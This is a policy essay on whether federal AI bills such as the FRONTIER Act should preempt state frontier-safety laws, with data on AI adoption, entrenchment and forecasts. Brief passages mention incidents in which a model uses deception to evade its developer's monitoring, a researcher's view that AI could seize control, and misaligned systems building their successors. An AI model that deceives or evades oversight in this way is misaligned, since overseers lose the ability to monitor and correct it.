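AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, would probably survive the FRONTIER Act. The Act would preempt state requirements to disclose information about a model's training only where the disclosures relate to assessing, monitoring, communicating or mitigating catastrophic risks. A training data summary mostly helps people such as authors who want to know whether a company used their work. A developer could argue that the summary also shows whether a model learned from dangerous biology papers. That argument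 seems weak, because almost any fact about a model bears on its risks, so accepting it would make the limit meaningless.

The table extends the comparison to other state laws. The June column is based on Trahan's office and Bullock. The July column is based on the sponsors' summary for the frontier safety laws and on the bill's wording for the other laws.

| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
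|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Displaced | Displaced |
| California AB 2013, training-data summaries | Displaced | Probably survives |
| California SB 942, watermarks on AI content | Partly displaced | Probably survives |
| Texas's TRAIGA, which bans developing AI to make child sexual abuse material | Almost certainly displaced in part | Probably survives |
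| Idaho's child-safety rules for chatbots | Uncertain | Probably survives |

### How a clause keeps the window open or shuts it

The simplest way to preserve the states' power is to make the federal rule a floor. The June draft would have given companies 15 days, but with a floor New York could have kept its 72-hour deadline. Floors also let states write laws that Congress can later copy. Bullock notes that the June draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's SB 53. If Congress had frozen state AI laws in 2025, it could not have borrowed from SB 53. A ceiling could leave the next Congress without state models when it has to update these rules.

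If lawmakers insist on a ceiling, how much they give up depends on its scope. The FRONTIER Act blocks states roughly where the federal government would act, while the June draft blocks them over a much larger area. Even a ceiling that matches the federal duties at first can later stop matching them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds of computing power and spending that determine who is covered, but not lower them. If better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover those models. States might be able to regulate some of them, because the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models, so much of the ceiling would not apply to smaller ones.

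In the June draft, the main federal duties would expire on the same day as the preemption, so supporters of regulation would need a renewal as much as companies would. Those supporters would have a weaker bargaining position than consumer groups had over credit reporting in 2003, when only the preemption was due to expire. They would also have little evidence to use, because companies would have up to a year to publish their frameworks, leaving as little as two years of experience before the deadline. In any case, Congress has often made temporary preemption permanent.

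The FRONTIER Act has no end date, and ARI criticises it for permanently restricting the states. But a permanent law would encourage auditing firms to invest, because they have to hire specialists and win licences, and few would do so for a market that might disappear in three years. Congress could keep this incentive by making the duties permanent and letting only the preemption expire.

Both House bills would displace state laws on the day of enactment, before most of the federal duties began. Large developers would have up to a year to replace the frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, which has been in force since the start of 2026. Most would probably leave those frameworks online in the meantime, but no state could enforce them.

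The gap could be longer for the FRONTIER Act's licensed assessments. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest companies would have to hire an assessor within a year after the department first licensed one with room for a new client. Even if the department licensed such an assessor as soon as the rules were due, the hiring deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment. The bill sets no deadline for issuing that first licence, and the department missed its March 2026 deadline for listing onerous state laws. ARI expects the assessment market to take years to set up. The obvious remedy is to let each state duty lapse only when its federal counterpart takes effect.

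The invented example of a product with a five-year window for regulation shows how these choices compare. The ten states and the federal agency have the same yearly chances of finding a workable rule as before, but the agency now needs a year to start.

| Design | Chance of finding a rule in time |
|---|---|
| Floor; states keep working throughout | 97% |
| Three-year ceiling; federal work continues afterwards | 85% |
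| Three-year ceiling; federal work ends with it | 77% |
| Permanent ceiling that starts when federal work starts | 75% |
| Permanent ceiling from the day of enactment | 59% |

Delaying a permanent ceiling by one year raises the chance by 16 percentage points, almost as much as ending both the ceiling and the federal work after three years. If Congress kept renewing a three-year ceiling together with the federal duties, the chance would be 59%, the same as with a permanent ceiling. These figures are for ranking the designs and are not predictions about AI. They also apply only within a ceiling's scope, so the lowest figure would affect far fewer subjects under the FRONTIER Act than under the June draft.

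Neither House bill includes a waiver like California's for vehicle emissions, but both let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and sue companies. This role matters most if the federal government is reluctant to enforce the law, and it would keep some expertise in the states. But a state would generally have to notify federal officials before suing, and it could not sue over a violation already in a federal case. If the federal government filed later, the state's suit would stop while the federal one continued. An administration friendly to a company could therefore sue it first and settle on easy terms.

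### The case for one standard

A national rule suits frontier models better than it suits most products. A handful of companies make these models, and the worst accidents would cross state lines. Each company sells the same model across the country and could not reasonably train a separate one for each state. The sponsors made this argument for a single standard in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). In the same release, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, warned that "the window to get AI policy right is closing" and welcomed uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork". An earlier article by Obernolte and Trahan also gave the need for uniformity as one of its reasons, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026).

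State frontier safety laws differ little so far. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their core requirements and differ in details such as reporting deadlines and fines. A company that meets the strictest version of each requirement comes close to complying with all three. The sponsors' case against a patchwork of state laws therefore rests mostly on laws that states have yet to pass. However, the public would also lose little if Congress replaced the three laws with an equally strong federal one.

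A better argument for federal action is that the federal government can do things a state cannot, and Bullock gives audits as an example. Illinois's law requires outside audits, but the companies choose and pay their auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules. He expects auditors to compete to be the least troublesome. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and withdraw the licence of a firm that approves unsafe work. California's law has a similar weakness. Bullock writes that xAI complies with it by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms.

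Doing nothing also has drawbacks. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Whether or not the decision was wise, officials were improvising with powers that Congress had written for other purposes, and the company got no hearing. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, and would give the developer a right to a hearing.

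### The narrower bargain and the objections

Bullock calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting with federal rules on the same subjects. He argues that Congress should handle any other preemption issue by issue.

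One of his reasons is that the June draft would have blocked any laws states might have passed in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when AI will be more capable and its risks harder to deny. State laws have also proved much easier to pass than federal ones, so a federal framework written in 2026 might stay in place long after it became inadequate. The FRONTIER Act goes a long way towards his bargain on scope, but it has no end date, which makes it more likely that an inadequate framework would stay in place.

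The June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort overall but feared that the audits would expose trade secrets. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would replace the floor set by state laws with a federal ceiling, and ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to drop it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said any such bill should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

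State legislators would lose the most power under the 2026 bills, which address only part of the complaint many legislators made about the moratorium. States could help enforce the federal rules, but their legislatures could not strengthen them if they proved too weak.

ARI also objects to the federal rule in the July bill. Under it, a company's safety measures would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and the company would make that judgement first. A developer that expects enormous benefits could therefore justify a considerable risk. Licensed assessors and emergency orders would provide a check, but the assessors might arrive late and the orders could be issued only if the danger were imminent.

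The July bill also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protection. Bullock had called that protection inadequate because it covered only employees who reported a breach of federal law, and a dangerous project may be legal. California's own whistleblower rules would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, since its ceiling covers disclosures by developers, not by their employees.

These groups face much the same choice as Minnesota's health coalition did in 1997. Holding out worked there, but the state legislature could easily return to the subject the next year, while Congress has passed no general AI law so far.

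### After the midterms

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since 23 July, when the House referred it to two committees. In the Senate, Cruz cancelled a committee vote planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will die.

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote, so a freeze on state laws with no federal rule now has very little chance. But their leaders also have reservations about the bipartisan bills. A House Democratic commission on AI found that the June draft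 did "not meet the enormity of the moment".

The November proposals fit the new Congress better, but a floor would not give companies the single standard they wanted in return for accepting federal duties. Without the companies' support, a bill would be less likely to get the Republican votes it needs to reach 60 in the Senate, and President Trump could veto it. A narrow ceiling that starts only when the federal duties do, and later expires, would give companies a few years of uniform rules while letting states prepare their next laws. None of the published texts combines those features.

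## How entrenched AI already is

How much any of these designs would help depends on how hard AI has already become to regulate. The history of cigarettes suggests five signs of entrenchment: dependent users, sunk investment, public revenue, other industries with a stake in the product, and laws that assume it will stay on sale. At the end of 2026, some of these signs are strong for AI and others are barely visible.

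### Users and workplaces

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). It also had more than 100 million paying subscribers. OpenAI reported over 50 million in February, but that figure excluded business plans, so comparing the two overstates the growth.

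Half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), though Pew worded the question differently in 2024. That is a larger share than smoked in 1965. But the average smoker then had more than a pack a day, whereas only 24% of adults used a chatbot daily, according to Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026).

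Chatbots don't cause nicotine withdrawal, but some people have become attached to theirs. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), one adult in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support, and a smaller share for companionship. ChatGPT users also send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, and use it for nearly twice as many kinds of work, according to OpenAI figures in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). If those figures leave out people who stopped using it, they overstate how attached a typical new user becomes.

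Businesses are further behind. Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a sample of American employers whether they have recently used AI in any part of the business. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's tabulation in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Because of an executive order, the bureau then changed the question to ask about "Super Intelligence" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share under the new wording was 25.0% at the start of November. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share had already averaged about 41% under the old wording.

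Firms adopted AI slightly faster than they had expected. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers December to early May, reports that 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using it within six months.

At these rates of growth, the share of firms using AI would double in about 21 months, and ChatGPT's weekly users in about 22. Both are close to the fast case in the earlier example, in which the cost of a rule doubled every 18 months. But the cost of a rule may not rise at the same rate as use, and the share of firms using AI can double only twice because it starts at a quarter.

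Most firms also don't depend on AI yet. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same Census survey, found that 57% of the firms using AI in late 2025 and early 2026 used it in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. A firm in that position could comply with a strict rule, or stop using AI altogether, at little cost.

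In August 2026, 16% of American employees used AI daily at work and 32% used it at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but at most 17% in seven of the ten industries Gallup covers. In organisations that had introduced AI, 65% of employees thought it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. A rule that took AI away from programmers would already be expensive, but most other workplaces could adjust.

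### Investment, share prices and the law

Investment in AI is becoming entrenched faster than use. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports President Trump's argument against state rules: the industry is spending trillions of dollars and driving the economy, and a clutter of state laws would put this at risk in the race with China. Much of the money goes into data centres, which, like cigarette factories, are expensive to build and cheap to keep running.

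Data centres, however, are more adaptable than cigarette factories. The same building can train different models or serve existing ones to customers, so a law requiring safety tests before release would barely reduce its value, while a limit on total computing would reduce it considerably. Owners and lenders therefore have much more reason to fight limits on the scale of AI development than to fight safety rules.

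Many people who never use AI have a stake in it through the stock market. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November midterms, which Smith sees as a response to the new Congress. According to Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter (*AI #196*, 2026), prices fell so far that Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. State attorneys general had similarly come to Philip Morris's aid in 2003. Because the market fell before Congress had passed anything, legislators now have a rough idea of how investors might react if it passed a law.

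Governments collect income and corporate taxes from AI companies, but unlike tobacco, AI has no federal excise tax and no settlement that pays the states more when sales are higher. AI is even less entrenched in law, because Congress has passed nothing for it like the six statutes that kept the FDA from regulating cigarettes. A preemption act would be the first such statute.

### Models that companies cannot recall

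A company that runs its model on its own computers can change or withdraw it at any time, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. It loses this control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running, altering and sharing the model.

Large companies continue to publish weights. Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, at the start of December, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The best open models are some months behind the strongest ones that companies sell, so a new ability that is closely held today will probably be available in a downloadable model before long. A state can still fine a business that offers such a model for a banned purpose, as Minnesota does with tools that make nude images of real people, but it cannot reach a copy on a private computer in another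 country. Safety-testing rules for open models therefore have to apply before release.

| What a rule would restrict | Who would bear the cost | How easily a government could act later |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday use of chatbots | Half of adults and about a quarter of firms | Harder each year, though companies can change hosted models quickly |
| Data centres | Owners, lenders, chip makers and shareholders | Hard to limit once built; easy to govern what runs in them |
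| Weights already published | Anyone who has a copy | Almost impossible |
| Training, testing and release of the next frontier models | A few companies and their investors | Still open, until each release |

The frontier safety laws cover the last row, and the federal bills would displace state law there. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed training its next model because of safety concerns, and OpenAI supported a slower pace without committing to specific measures. Anthropic's decision shows that a frontier developer can still postpone a model without withdrawing anything from its customers, but not that other developers would accept a legal requirement to do the same.

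### What the state laws have tested

California and New York passed frontier safety laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. Colorado tried to regulate how companies use AI to make decisions about people.

| State law | Status in December 2026 | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since the start of 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
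| New York RAISE Act | Passed in 2025 | Similar duties; reports within 72 hours; company filings with the state; fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 with almost unanimous support | Duties and fines like New York's, and outside audits |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Never enforced; a narrower law takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Notice to people when AI helps make important decisions about them |

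SB 53 has the longest record, about eleven months. Its main visible result is a set of published frameworks, some of them vague, including xAI's, which Bullock has criticized. No one can yet tell whether the law has prevented any harm, and comparing states will not settle the question because each company sells the same model everywhere.

The frontier laws are more useful as tests of legal design. In under a year, state legislators moved from asking companies to describe their precautions to working out who should check those precautions. The next step after Illinois's audits would be to license the auditors. Virginia's legislators considered this but settled for a study.

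State laws also preserve requirements that Congress might drop. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the June draft left out one kind of incident that the state laws cover, in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. A federal ceiling based on that draft would have removed the duty to report such incidents just as companies began to rely on AI for their own research. The draft did borrow Connecticut's recent requirement that employers disclose AI's part in mass layoffs.

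Rules on how people use AI make better experiments, because they can differ between states. Both Republican and Democratic states have restricted how chatbots may interact with children. Researchers could compare children's experiences in states with and without such rules, much as economists compared restaurants in towns with and without smoking bans.

Colorado has yet to enforce either version of its law, so it has produced no evidence. ABC News reports that lawmakers in other states have also retreated from broad attempts to regulate AI, including efforts to hold developers responsible for bias, and returned with narrower bills. Some of this is probably learning and some is fear of the industry or of Washington, but the bills alone are not enough to tell which is which. States kept trying despite the federal threats. According to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, legislators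 had introduced more AI bills by June 2026 than in the previous year, and some of the sponsors were Republicans.

Federal measures have meanwhile been mostly voluntary. A White House order in June set up a framework that lets some frontier developers show models to the government before release so it can assess security risks.

### Legislative time and AI time

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its forecast dates sharply forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

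Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%.

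The table compares their forecast with the timetable of the federal bills, on the generous assumption that Congress passes one on 1 July 2027.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| AI that replaces the best human AI researchers, as forecast | Probably during 2027 |
| Large developers' federal safety frameworks due | By July 2028 |
| Licensed assessments due under the FRONTIER Act | January 2029 at the earliest |
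| End of a three-year freeze like the one in the June draft | July 2030 |

If the forecast is right, most of the federal duties would begin after the event that makes them urgent, and states would get their powers back about three years after it. The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have lasted even longer past the event, until mid-2035, and the five-year compromise would have run until mid-2030.

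State legislatures are faster than Congress. California's governor vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Congress took nine years to give the FDA authority over tobacco after the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had none. In the 19 months since the House passed the AI moratorium, Congress has enacted neither a freeze on state AI laws nor a federal rule.

Models change faster than either kind of legislature acts. Willison used OpenAI's GPT-5 to draw a chart of AI adoption in September 2025 and GPT-6 Astra to update it in early November 2026. If a new generation arrived every 14 months, a three-year freeze would cover two or three generations.

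### How far to trust the forecasts

The group's forecasts have changed considerably. In *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario, AI takes over its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

By then the forecasters had already moved their dates later. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers was late 2029. By the spring it was mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. They made their sharpest revision less than three months after that update.

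A legislator could reasonably discount a group that changes its mind this often, though its recent errors have been in expecting too little. The November forecast also uses more than one method. Simple extrapolations of several trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but they are not independent, since most rely on estimates of how much AI is speeding up work at one or two companies. Some of those estimates come from the companies' own staff, and Lifland and colleagues warn that these may be too optimistic. They also published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors.

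Other informed people disagree, in both directions. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions from many sceptics, and from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI systems might seize control within six to twelve months and wants development paused until alignment and security are much better. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, by contrast, expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over three years. They answered before the November estimates, and a technology can advance quickly in laboratories while offices change slowly. Still, these groups expect very different futures. A three-year freeze would do little more harm than in the slow case of the worked example if the executives are right, and would be a minor part of the problem if Christiano is right.

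If the automated researcher arrives two years later than forecast, in 2029, it would still come before July 2030, and the comparison with the three-year freeze would hold. If it arrives after 2030, a freeze that expires on time would leave states some opportunity to act first. The argument about timing therefore depends on AI advancing quickly, but not on the forecast being exact.

### Why fast replacement helps regulators

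AI models do not stay in use for long, which is the most important reply to fears about entrenchment. When Congress exempted cigarettes that were already on sale in 2007, it protected brands that people still smoke. A rule that exempted every AI model released before 2027 would protect models that most customers will have stopped using within a year or two. Legislators could therefore exempt existing models and still regulate the ones nearly everyone uses after the next release.

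The same turnover helps governments correct mistakes. Old cars stay on the road for a decade or more after a country tightens emissions standards, but a company can update a hosted chatbot for all its users in a day. If a testing rule proved too weak, a legislature could strengthen it in time for the next generation of models, without asking anyone to scrap what they own. On this view, AI is much closer to Collingridge's ideal of a correctable technology than nuclear power was.

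This is a strong argument for rules on new models, and it means that user growth alone does not make it too late for such rules. But it applies mainly to hosted models. It fails for published weights, and it has little force for data centres or for the schools and firms that reorganise their work around AI, since a new model fits into the same routines as the old one.

It also assumes that release is the right moment to intervene. The system that Lifland and colleagues forecast would do its most consequential work inside the company that built it, perhaps before any customer saw it. They warn that companies are not on track to align such a system, meaning to make its aims reliably match the company's, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. If they are right, turnover makes the problem worse, because each generation helps produce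 the next. The state frontier laws do require companies to explain how they decide on internal use, but that is a much lighter duty than having to pass a test.

Users can also change suppliers easily. OpenAI passed one billion active users months later than it had planned because competitors slowed its growth, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If a government restricted one unsafe model, most of its users could move to another the same afternoon, and the company would find it harder than Uber did to mobilize its customers against the government. Smokers could change brands just as easily, however, and that never made cigarettes as a whole easier to restrict. Switching makes it easier to restrict one model or company, but it doesn't help pass a rule that all the companies oppose.

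### Whether a crisis would reopen the window

A serious accident could quickly change the politics of AI regulation, and legislators may be counting on this. Fatal collisions did the same for aviation in 1958, when air travel was already well established. An AI system that caused a large blackout or helped someone make a biological weapon would probably have a similar effect.

Crises have not always helped regulators, though. The closest thing to a crisis for cigarettes was the Surgeon General's 1964 report on lung cancer, and Congress responded with a mild warning and a preemption clause. In November 2026, the crisis that led Trump to intervene was a fall in share prices, and he acted to steady Nvidia.

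A government's options after an accident depend on the powers and staff it already has. Under a floor, a state could respond in its next legislative session without waiting for Congress. Under a ceiling or a freeze, Congress would have to act first, on whatever evidence it had, or federal officials would have to improvise again with laws written for something else.
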